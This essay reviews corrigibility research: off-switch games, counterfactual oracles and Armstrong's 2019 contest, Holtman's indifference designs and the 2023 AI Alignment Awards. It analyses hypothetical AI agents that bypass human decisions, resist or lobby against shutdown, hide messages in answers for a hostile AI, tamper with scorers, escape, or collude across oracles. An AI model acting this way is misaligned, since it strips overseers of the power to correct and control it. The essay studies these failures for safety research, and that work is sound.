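The problem can also appear earlier, if the robot has another way to find out what it needs to know. If the chance of harm is again 0.3 and the human makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, letting the human decide is worth 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 6 = 6.35. If the robot can disable the switch, find the answer in the human's private records and decide for itself, it gets 7 minus whatever it loses by investigating. It will do this if the loss is below 0.65. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in their conclusion, calling it an important limitation of their model that the off-switch is the robot's only source of information.

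The simplest reply is that a robot that knows what people want will do it, so people have little need to stop the robot. "The Off-Switch Game" adds in a footnote that the human may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't, so even a robot with perfect knowledge of human preferences can have a reason to ask. Both replies assume that what the robot has learned is true. An AI with Carey's sign error can also run out of things to learn, and it will then be confident in the wrong goal. This is when its designers would most want a working switch, but the human's objections would have no effect on the AI.

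Another possible reply is to keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. This strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty reduced that value, and the reduction was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

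Some loss of deference may also be acceptable. Few people would want an assistant that asks for permission before picking up each cup, and a robot that asks only when it has real doubts might be safe enough. Its safety would then depend on how accurate those doubts are, especially about irreversible actions.

### Misleading answers

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that a little human unreliability can remove an AI's incentive to defer. In its example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob treats every value of the booking to her between −10 and 90 as equally likely, so it is 90 per cent confident that she would want the room. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more.

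Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or because she isn't honest about what she wants. When she would like the hotel, it is worth 45 on average, and when she wouldn't, it is worth −5. Deferring to her answer is therefore worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If Rob started out even more confident, a smaller error rate would be enough.

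The example also shows the difference between learning from Alice and deferring to her. The off-switch theorem resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. Rob would accept hearing Alice's answer but not being bound by it. With ε at 2 per cent, a "no" from Alice still leaves about a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. Booking it is then worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob would book it despite her answer.

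Neth also questions whether AI agents would always value information. The standard result assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent can reasonably avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow that it might update badly.

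One answer is that Rob is right not to defer to an unreliable human, much as the car is right to ignore the toddler. Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally given its beliefs, but points out that designers have to supply those beliefs. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. If deference depends on the AI's initial beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. In Neth's other example, an AI is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and carries it out without asking.

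### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes a different assumption. Its human is perfectly rational and shares the AI's goal exactly, but each has information that the other lacks.

In one example, the human wants to delete some files. The operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be written for the older version or the newer one, and only the AI knows which. It can run the code, ask the human whether to run it, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Running the code gives these payoffs:

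| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. The payoffs add up to −2 on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and to 4 on version 2.0, so the human agrees. Always asking is therefore worth an average of 4 ÷ 4 = 1 across the four equally likely cases.

The AI does better if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code yields 3 or −1, depending on the version. The human refuses the newer code on version 1.0, which yields 0, and allows it on version 2.0, which yields 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The best AI for this human therefore bypasses the human half the time, although neither has made a mistake. An outside observer could not tell it from an AI that runs the code because it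 has the wrong goal.

There is always an optimal arrangement in which the AI defers if the human knows everything the AI knows, as in the original game, while an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks when the human sees only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. When the human can see the full version number, the AI stops asking about one of its two types of code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

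Communication can solve the problem in the original file example. If the AI tells the human which code it has, the human can allow the code only when it matches the system, which raises the average to (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2 with the AI always deferring. This works because a single message can convey everything the AI knows. For cases where it can't, Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one additional message makes it switch from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

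## How did the counterfactual oracle fare in public discussion?

An oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle uses the earlier trick of conditioning on a rare random event, and earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. In 2019, Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to ask it. Readers also found flaws, some of which still give the oracle a reason to manipulate people.

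### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a forecast. If an oracle publishes one, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, so it is wrong by 1.8, while a forecast of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5. An oracle scored on accuracy therefore does better to forecast 10.5.

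Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers. If a trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices rise. A predicted fall would also come true, because people would sell. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes worry that an oracle would choose whichever answer makes the world easiest to predict, and they suggest that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

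Developers could build such an oracle without meaning to. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a system might compare possible predictions by their expected scores, or competition might favour systems whose predictions influence events.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and release gives it the highest possible reward. In that case, an ordinary oracle would give such an answer to any question.

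### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Somebody asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With a small probability ε, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a score of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
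5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits to see what F turns out to be and scores the oracle on how close it came.

The score in step 5, S(F, o), has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the answer with the best average score is the expected value of F. One such rule penalises the squared error. If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6 gives an average penalty of 4, while answering 5 gives an average penalty of 5.

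The oracle's expected score is

ε × E[S(F, o) | erased] + (1 − ε) × 0

The second term is 0 whatever readers do, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. In the first term, nobody reads the answer, so E[F | erased, o] = E[F | erased]. The oracle's best answer is therefore E[F | erased].

For the company, that is 6. If ε is 0.01, the expected penalty is 0 for forecasting 6 and 0.01 × 4.5², or about 0.2, for forecasting 10.5. A message meant to persuade people to release the oracle does no better than forecasting 6. If people read it, the oracle has already received its 0 and shut down, and if they don't, the message is scored as a bad forecast.

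Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, with readers reacting as in the example above. The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero. When readers saw the forecasts, its error stayed above zero because their reactions raised profits by 30 per cent.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about incentives by mapping which variables affect which. The oracle's reward doesn't depend on what happens after people read its answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence what happens then.

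The design limits what people can ask, because the automated system must be able to score the answer after an erasure. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment after an erasure.

### The $1,000 contest

In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong invited questions for two designs, the counterfactual oracle and a low-bandwidth oracle. The best entry for each design would win $350, and the remaining $300 was for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. The low-bandwidth oracle, the other design in the 2017 paper, chooses from a short list of answers that people have reason to think safe. People do read its answer before scoring it, but the oracle has little room to manipulate them because it can only choose from the list.

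Entrants had until 31 August 2019 to post their questions as comments. They had to say how long each run would last and how to score the answer by the end of it. In general, they couldn't use other oracles on the same problem.

Because of these restrictions, people had to ask questions indirectly. Armstrong's example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. People would commit to picking two projects at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They could then ask the oracle to predict which project would beat its rivals most consistently.

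Many entries asked the counterfactual oracle to predict work that people would otherwise do themselves. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, wanted it to predict the best future posts on the AI Alignment Forum. A program would score its answer by similarity to the real posts. A reader called cousin_it suggested asking for the message that people would write to their past selves after a week without the oracle's answer. Others asked for mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, or for forecasts of crimes, share prices and votes.

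William_S proposed giving the low-bandwidth oracle a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible criticisms. The oracle would pick one criticism, and people would pick another at random. After thinking about both, they would reward the oracle if its choice had been more useful. Some entries didn't fit either design. One person wanted to ask "What is good?", but scoring the answer would already require a definition of "good".

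Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*:

| Winner | Prize | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | $350 | Having a counterfactual oracle predict the results of human work |
| Wei Dai and William_S | $350, jointly | Having a low-bandwidth oracle find evidence of crimes, or criticise plans |
| cousin_it | $150 | A flaw involving chains of oracles |
| evhub | $50 | Having an oracle help people answer questions by answering subquestions |
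| paulfchristiano | $50 | A critique of evhub's idea |
| Gurkenglas | $25 | Using oracles to see how predictable history was |
| romeostevensit | $25 | An outline of issues around oracles |

The last two usernames in the $50 rows belong to the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Two of these prizes were for criticism. Wei Dai suggested that future contests set money aside for criticism, in a reply to Armstrong's reminder *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019).

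### An accurate answer about another world

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the prediction may no longer hold once someone reads it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. In the paper's model, the chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. If it announces 0.4, the founder and her investors react, and the chance falls to about 0.31.

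This objection doesn't refute the incentive claim, since the oracle didn't choose 0.4 for its effect. The problem does make the answer less useful, but how much depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once they act on them. For questions like the founder's, Heitzig proposes reporting the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct whichever part of it people act on. In the example, this set contains values between 0.1 and 0.4. A fixed rule determines the set, so the oracle can't choose between self-fulfilling answers, but the founder gets a less precise answer.

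Wei Dai noticed another gap when proposing that the oracle predict crimes and disasters. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an attack that would destroy the scoring system. The oracle's forecast affects its score only if the system survives, so its best answer is that there will be no such attack. A reader suggested setting the score in advance as if the attack would happen, and correcting it later if it didn't. Wei Dai doubted that this would work for an oracle that learns from its scores, because it would never learn from attacks that destroyed it. It could still learn to predict failed attacks, and those predictions might serve as a warning.

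### Messages from a hostile AI

The flaw that won cousin_it $150 arose from their own entry. Suppose a hostile AI takes over after an erasure but before the week is up, and writes the message to the past in place of the oracle's owners. The oracle predicts that message accurately, and when there is no erasure, as is usual, people read the prediction. The message might trick them into building the hostile AI sooner.

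Several oracles could pass such messages further back in time. Suppose each oracle predicts two days ahead, and a hostile AI would otherwise appear on Friday. Thursday's oracle could pass on a message that leads people to build the AI on Thursday. Wednesday's oracle would then predict a world containing that AI, and could pass on a message that leads people to build it on Wednesday. cousin_it concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers.

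Wei Dai thought this was too categorical. The hostile AI would have to spend resources in its own world to gain power in a world where the erasure hadn't happened, and not every AI would see a reason to do that. Another suggestion was to stop using oracles after an erasure until the period covered by the erased prediction had passed. The erased world would then contain no later oracles to pass messages back, which cousin_it called "a big improvement". This precaution doesn't help if a hostile AI would appear within a single oracle's prediction period. Armstrong recommended keeping those periods short, so that such an AI would have little time to take over.

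So far the oracle has only made an accurate prediction, so the incentive claim still holds even though the answer is dangerous. The claim fails if the hostile AI can also control the score. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) lists this as one of the problems the design doesn't solve.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9, and after an erasure there is a 1 per cent chance that a hostile AI takes over the scoring system. It will give a score of 1 if the stored answer contains a message that helps it, and 0 otherwise. The oracle can hide the message in the last few digits of its answer, which lowers its ordinary score by 0.001. Its expected scores after an erasure are:

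honest answer: 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.891

answer with the message: 0.99 × 0.899 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.900

The oracle therefore includes the message. The proof assumed that an answer nobody reads has no effect on events, but here the hostile AI reads it.

### Several oracles and repeated questions

Suppose two firms each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the company's profit, and the erasures are independent. When an erasure hides the first oracle's forecast, people still read the second's. The first oracle's best forecast is therefore 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the second's, and the second's is 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the first's. Both conditions hold only if each forecast is 10.5, so the self-fulfilling forecast has returned.

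Rubi and Johannes illustrate the same problem with an example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Neither oracle can improve its own score by influencing its readers, so the original proof still holds for each oracle separately. But the proof no longer ensures that their answers describe a world without oracles, and if there are several self-fulfilling answers, the oracles might settle on a harmful one.

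The incentive claim can fail if each oracle treats its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles will choose. Armstrong acknowledged that two such oracles could cooperate without communicating. Each would include in its answer a design for an AI that would give the other the highest possible score.

One remedy for the forecasting problem is to have a single random event erase every oracle's answer. This would also keep training practical, since two independent 1 per cent erasures coincide only once in 10,000 runs. But rival firms would have to agree to it, and they could not be sure that nobody else was running an oracle. Another possibility is to ask each oracle about a world in which oracles can't exist. Rubi and Johannes point out that such a world might be too different from ours for the answer to be useful, and that nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict it.

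Asking the same question again causes similar trouble. Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned against putting a question whose answer was erased to a second oracle, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want an answer to every question and to be tempted to ask again in different words. The rule against asking again is simple, but it leaves operators without some answers.

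Hubinger's contest entry deliberately used the oracle during erasures. A person would answer the erased question with the oracle's help on subquestions, and the oracle's score would depend on how well it had predicted the person's answer. Wei Dai asked whether the oracle might answer the subquestions in ways that made the person's answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that this wouldn't happen if the oracle cared only about its score on the current question, and that an oracle with broader aims would be a problem in any case.

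Another reader described how the oracle could fail even with the intended scoring. It could answer every question with a convincing argument for repeating that same argument. People would repeat it, and each prediction would be perfect. Hubinger considered scoring an answer only when erasures also hid all the answers to the subquestions. Wei Dai pointed out that people would then have to answer the whole tree of questions themselves. With three subquestions per question, the tenth level down would have 59,049 questions.

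### Attacking the scorer

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that the oracle could affect the world only through its answers, and that it couldn't manipulate the automated scoring system. Critics were less willing to make these assumptions about a superintelligent AI. An oracle needs time to think before it shuts down, and might use that time to escape, copy itself or tamper with the scoring system.

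Alex Turner, lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, argued to Wei Dai that the scorer is a physical system like any other. He wrote that making it hard to hack has the same drawback as building a stronger box, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Wei Dai replied that a very simple scorer would at least reduce the risk. Such a scorer could keep the oracle's answer in memory and measure its distance from an independently recorded result.

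Wei Dai later realized that even an oracle whose goal was a genuinely accurate answer might break out and change the result to match its answer. A safe oracle would have to act as though it had no influence on the result, even if it did. The incentive claim fails if the oracle can tamper with the scorer or the result, because its actions can then raise its score after an erasure.

### Getting such an oracle from training

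The proof describes an oracle that already maximises the intended score. In his post, Wei Dai asks how to produce one with machine learning and restates the design as a training method. The system keeps learning while people use it, but only from a random selection of its answers, which people never see before the results are known. Because the selection happens after the system has answered, the system can't behave well in training and differently in use.

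The method is slow because with a 1 per cent chance of erasure the system learns from only one answer in 100. Some readers also worried that scoring all the others 0 would teach the system the wrong lesson, and Wei Dai suggested skipping those cases instead. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by having them happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning.

A harder problem is that training might produce a system with some other goal that earns the same scores. For instance, its goal might include future scores as well as the current one, and it might manipulate people to make later questions easier. A reader called Ofer illustrated this with an artificial training method that leaves a system unchanged after each success and replaces it with a random one after each failure. Over enough rounds, this favours systems that make sure they will succeed in future.

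Christiano answered that most training methods in use optimise each episode separately. Ofer later agreed that the example didn't apply to ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a system in small steps to reduce its current error. Hubinger still thought it plausible that training would produce systems that care about later episodes, because such systems might be simpler or easier to find. In the contest thread, Christiano had argued for studying which systems a training method would select, instead of reasoning about what would earn the highest reward.

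Later designs have moved in that direction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI and still uses questions about a world where the answer has no influence. It warns that if the imagined world contradicts the training data, any probability might look valid. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues contrast their version with earlier attempts to contain a finished superintelligence. They would train the predictor so that the consequences of its answers never affect what it learns, which should make it unlikely to develop preferences about those consequences. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones and nothing in training favours them.

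## Were working repairs overlooked?

Koen Holtman, a researcher with a background in physics and safety engineering, argued in comments on LessWrong that Soares and colleagues' 2015 paper *Corrigibility* had proved only that one construction fails, and that later papers got indifference methods to work. Yet the 2015 paper, Holtman wrote, "somehow launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard". Holtman attributed the construction's failure to using a conditional probability where it needed a causal counterfactual, a mistake that designers can correct. The evidence for this view is a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rourke and two of Holtman's own papers.

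### A switch at a fixed time

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted an agent to pursue one reward, R, until a set time and then another, R′, without planning around the change. At the switch, the agent gets a one-off payment:

payment = (the most it could still earn under R) − (what it expects to earn under R′)

If carrying on is worth 20 and the new reward is worth 12, the agent receives an extra 8 to make up the difference, for a total of 20. If the agent had prepared for the new reward and raised that reward's value to 15, it would receive an extra 5 and the total would still be 20. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent does what is best for R before the switch and what is best for R′ afterwards.

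In their concert example, the designer wants this lack of preparation. With the compensatory reward, the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands to sell more drinks later, so it gives them only to people who look old enough. It still serves everyone who has one. Armstrong observed in *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (2017) that the same kind of reward explains why interruptions don't distort Q-learning. Interruptions change the agent's policy but not its reward, and Q-learning's estimates don't depend on the policy it follows, so the compensatory reward is zero.

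The theorem assumes that the agent has a true model of the world and that the switch comes at a fixed time, so there is no human decision for the agent to influence. For cases where people do decide, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a causal counterfactual. The designer finds two events that the agent can't influence, one compatible only with people choosing the old goal and the other only with their choosing the new one. Each event activates the reward for that goal. Taylor's three-sided die, which occasionally blocks the button or forces it down, works this way.

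The definition also requires each event to be independent of the reward it activates, and Taylor's counterexamples violate this condition. A stuck button predicts a lower old reward if people respond by bombing the agent, and a higher one if the agent has bet on the button staying up. The theorem is still true, but a designer has to find events that nobody reacts to or bets on.

The payment rule is also fragile, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward. If the rule subtracts 99 per cent, the agent keeps a 1 per cent interest in the new reward, which should make the rule more stable but also gives the agent a slight reason to prepare. They hoped later research would move beyond indifference to agents that actively help people correct them.

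### The car factory

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), first released in 2019, simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. People will press the button after the sixth step unless the agent interferes. The agent can build 9 petrol cars instead of 10 and use the spare resources to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay. If each act of lobbying delays the press by two steps, nobody presses the button before the run ends.

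Holtman's correction is a payment at the moment of the press:

payment = (value of continuing with the old goal from here) − (value of pursuing the new goal from here)

"From here" means from the situation the factory has reached. If we ignore Holtman's discount on later rewards, 19 more steps of petrol cars would have been worth 380, and 19 steps of electric cars are worth 190. The agent receives the difference of 190 as compensation, so it ends up with 380 whether or not people press the button. Each act of lobbying loses it one petrol car and gains it nothing. This is the same compensation that Karl proposed under Soares's post in 2014, extended from three steps to many.

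Holtman also simulated the button-pressing arm. The agent can gamble one step's production, getting 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses, and the arm presses the button after a loss. With a version of the 2015 formula, the agent gambles even when its chance of winning is 0.3. With Holtman's payment, it gambles only when its chance is at least 0.5, so the arm no longer makes a bad bet look good. In this simulation the arm comes with the gamble and uses no resources, so a good bet can still lead to a needless press. If the agent had to use resources to get the arm, it would take the good bet without it.

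In the 2015 model, nothing could alter the agent's utility function. Holtman puts the function inside the simulated world, where the agent or somebody else can change it, and proves that the agent has a reason to protect the part that describes the new goal. Suppose that continuing with the old goal would be worth 20 at the moment of the press. The payment is then 20 minus the value that the formula calculates for the new goal:

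| What the agent did before the press | New goal's value in the formula | New goal's value in reality | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left everything alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Corrupted its description of the new goal | 10 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Let equipment for the new goal break | 6 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Built a sabotage device | 4 | 10 | 16 | 26 |

The formula calculates the new goal's value for an agent with an intact description of that goal. If the real agent has corrupted its description, it does worse than the calculated value and isn't compensated for the difference. If the equipment breaks, the formula includes the damage in its calculation and compensates the agent more, so the agent won't put any resources into maintenance. The 2015 agent left out the halt routine for the same reason.

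The sabotage device in the last row is Holtman's own counterexample. It inspects the agent's computer and slows production if the agent has only the new goal. The formula assumes such an agent, but the real agent's reward function combines both goals, so the device does nothing. The agent therefore receives a larger reward to compensate for damage that never happens, and it lobbies for an earlier button press to get that reward sooner.

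Holtman found this case while trying to complete the proof, which needed to assume that the world responds to agents in the same way whatever reward function they contain. That raised the question of whether an agent could make the assumption false. A revised compensation term is calculated for a hypothetical agent that still carries the combined function, so the device can't distinguish it from the real one, and the proof no longer needs the assumption.

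To make the agent maintain its equipment, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 if its ability to pursue the new goal falls below a set level. The agent will then give up a car to keep the electric production line from breaking. The designer has to choose the level in advance and decide which abilities to protect.

The proofs also assume that the agent can keep its reward function intact. In one simulation, an outsider offers the agent free petrol cars to remove the payment rule, and the agent accepts six. A separate penalty for changing the reward function raises the number needed to about 5,000, but also makes the agent easier to extort, since it will make concessions to avoid even an unlikely threat to its reward function.

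### Goals that people can upload later

In the car-factory design, designers must specify the new goal before the agent starts. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) adds an input terminal through which people can upload a new reward function as often as they like, including one that rewards the agent for stopping. After each upload, the design adjusts the agent's reward to compensate for the difference between the previous function and the new one. Designers therefore don't have to write a perfect shutdown goal in advance, a task that Soares and colleagues had left open.

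Holtman proves that this agent always acts exactly like one whose current goal will never change. A second theorem states that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future uploads, provided that nothing outside its computer reacts to the signal stored inside. Armstrong's 2014 blackmail deal depended on such a reaction. Holtman's version for learning agents withholds the signal from the part of the model that predicts the rest of the world, a fix that Soares had thought would be difficult to set up.

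But the other deal from 2014, which pays out only if the agent keeps working after the button is pressed, still works on Holtman's agent. The agent plans as if it will keep its current goal, so it accepts the deal and never collects. The example satisfies the assumptions of the first theorem, which implies that the agent will take the deal.

Holtman calls this way of planning "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies until the day a new policy takes effect. In one simulation, the agent stops production to build extra equipment for petrol cars just before people switch it to making electric ones, and never uses the equipment. Holtman considers some of this waste necessary to keep people in control, since an agent that ignores a coming change has no reason to lobby against it.

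Another simulation shows that the agent can still lobby to delay the upload. The agent calculates its compensating reward from a hypothetical future in which it ignores the upload and keeps making petrol cars. After three steps, people in that future conclude that the terminal is broken and disable the petrol equipment by force. Delaying the upload makes the hypothetical future more valuable because it also delays the attack. The agent lobbies when each act of lobbying delays the upload by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step. The problem resembles Yudkowsky's case of people who bomb an agent when its button fails. The agent stops lobbying when its lobbying power is higher, which Holtman found encouraging, but this result comes from one toy world.

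The designs compare as follows against the five requirements in the 2015 paper:

| Requirement | Armstrong and O'Rourke, fixed-time switch | Holtman, car factory | Holtman, input terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Proved for a switch to a shutdown reward at a set time | Proved if the agent can protect its reward function | Proved for an uploaded shutdown goal if the terminal works |
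| 2 and 3. Don't prevent or cause a press | No gain from resisting the switch, but no human decision in the model | No gain from the change of goal, but designers must make tampering costly | Indifference proved if nothing reacts to the stored signal, with some lobbying left over |
| 4. Build only agents that obey shutdown | Not met | Partly met, without a general proof | Not proved |
| 5. Otherwise do the normal work | Proved up to the switch | Proved, apart from the effects of the penalty | Proved |

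Tampering must leave the agent worse off, which is a real limitation. If disabling the button happened to raise production by 1 per cent, the car-factory agent would disable it. Holtman suggests having a remote centre send the agent regular permission messages signed with a secret key. The agent would shut down if the messages stopped, and faking them would take more resources than the agent could gain by doing so.

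Requirement 4 is harder to meet. An agent built to Holtman's 2019 design prefers a second assembly line that it can stop, because an unstoppable one would keep making petrol cars and trigger the penalty. But the penalty doesn't cover a subagent that makes only petrol engines, since the new goal counts only finished cars. Holtman counts the requirement as met because he expects capable agents to want helpers they can stop and redirect. Many agents may want this, but the paper doesn't prove it. Holtman's later paper describes the mathematics of controlling subagents as "still largely open".

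Carey and Everitt, who cite the later paper among the indifference methods, concluded in 2023 that no algorithm yet satisfied all of Soares's criteria. They used the 2015 paper's broader description of corrigibility, which also covers manipulation and the repair of safety equipment, so their conclusion doesn't contradict Holtman's theorems. They rate causal indifference, the method Taylor had described, above ordinary utility indifference because it makes the agent prepare for shutdown and avoid building subagents that won't obey. However, it gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed.

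### Turner's objection

The abstract of Holtman's 2019 paper describes a method for adding corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" agents and a proof that the method works in many non-hostile universes. Alex Turner, who had also criticised the counterfactual oracle, thought this promised too much. Turner wrote that if the claim were true, one could guarantee that AIXI, a mathematically idealised general-purpose agent that no computer could run, would do useful work without stopping people from deactivating it. Turner thought the paper had proved only that an agent satisfies a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations.

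Holtman agreed that this was broadly correct but asked why anyone would expect more from a mathematical paper. Five of the paper's six requirements came from the 2015 paper, and the sixth was about maintaining equipment. Much of its 35 pages covered the conditions under which the proofs hold. Holtman accused critics of having "utopian" expectations that one paper should settle every open problem in corrigibility and reduce the risk to zero. Turner replied that the comment was written after spending half an hour on the paper and reading about six pages, and that it was mainly about the abstract, not a judgement on the paper's contribution.

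In a more substantial disagreement, Turner asked how an agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's design doesn't try to, because a needless stop is better than relying on a classifier that might fail in an emergency. That is a reasonable choice for an off-switch, but Turner was also asking how designers could make a learned system's goal refer to the button. Holtman answered that engineers routinely get existing systems to recognise simple signals, and that they can test a system and then keep it in familiar surroundings. Turner doubted that people would survive testing a sufficiently powerful system, or that they could keep its surroundings familiar.

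Other readers raised the problem of training. One said that solving the version of the problem that MIRI had failed to solve would be "a big deal", but would still solve only a toy problem. This reader thought the hard part was knowing what kind of system a training process would produce. Holtman's theorems assume an agent that already maximises the specified function. The version for learning agents covers errors in the agent's predictions, but designers still supply the function and the rule for choosing actions. Holtman recommends using the method as one safety layer among several, alongside physical barriers and human supervision.

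### The walk to Tower Bridge

In 2025, material accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Soares retold the story of the shutdown problem. It described an agent that frightens its user after every setback so that presses of the shutdown button coincide with bad outcomes, and said that workshops with mathematicians had produced no really good idea. After a few minutes' thought, a reader posted what seemed to be a solution. Another reader suggested comparing it with Armstrong's old papers. The proposal turned out to be utility indifference with a known correction for managing the news, and the first reader took the post down because the idea wasn't new.

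In the reader's example, Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If somebody presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets £10 for the 10 extra minutes. The calculation uses his actual position and the traffic at that moment. If a road closure has already made him late for the bridge, the payment won't cover that delay, so he gains nothing by arranging for someone to press the button after a setback.

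The reader thought this completely solved the narrow problem of changing an agent's goal without giving it a reason to control the button, and wondered why the book called the problem open, or at least implied it was. This supports part of Holtman's complaint, because the retelling described the defect in the 2015 formula but left out the correction, even though Soares had taken part in the 2014 discussion where Karl proposed it.

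Soares and his co-authors had asked for more than indifference to the button, and the reader's own example shows what is missing. Suppose Bob could take a route that leaves him 21 minutes from the bridge and 22 from the cathedral. If Alice pressed the button, he would reach the cathedral 8 minutes sooner than by his usual route. But his extra payment would be £1 instead of £10, so he would end up £1 worse off whether or not she pressed it. Bob therefore takes the usual route, even if he is almost certain that Alice is about to press the button.

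## Have the newer proposals held up?

Several designs published since 2023 change which outcomes the agent compares, or give it different goals from the start, instead of compensating it for a change of goal. Most come with theorems, and critics have again looked for situations that the theorems don't cover.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards, a contest that announced its winners in 2023, offered prizes for new work on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that merely resembled the intended one during training. The contest drew 118 entries, and four of the seven main prizes went to work on corrigibility. Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth judged the final round.

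| Winner | Prize | Entry | Judge's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Two theorems on the shutdown problem, and a proposal for agents with incomplete preferences | Soares liked the analysis of which assumptions to weaken, but wanted it shorter and with much more on the effects of breaking the standard axioms of utility theory |
| Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | A proof that two attractive conditions conflict | Soares expected it to be a useful tool for analysing proposals |
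| Ethan Perez and three colleagues | $6,000 | Tests written by language models, including tests of the wish to avoid shutdown | Ngo found the data useful but the individual tests limited |
| Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | Correcting an agent's beliefs after shutdown and then redeploying it, so that it has something to gain from shutting down | Ngo thought this would probably require ways to find out what powerful models believe |

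Nelson acknowledged that an agent certain of its reward function would gain nothing from shutting down, which is again the problem of fully updated deference.

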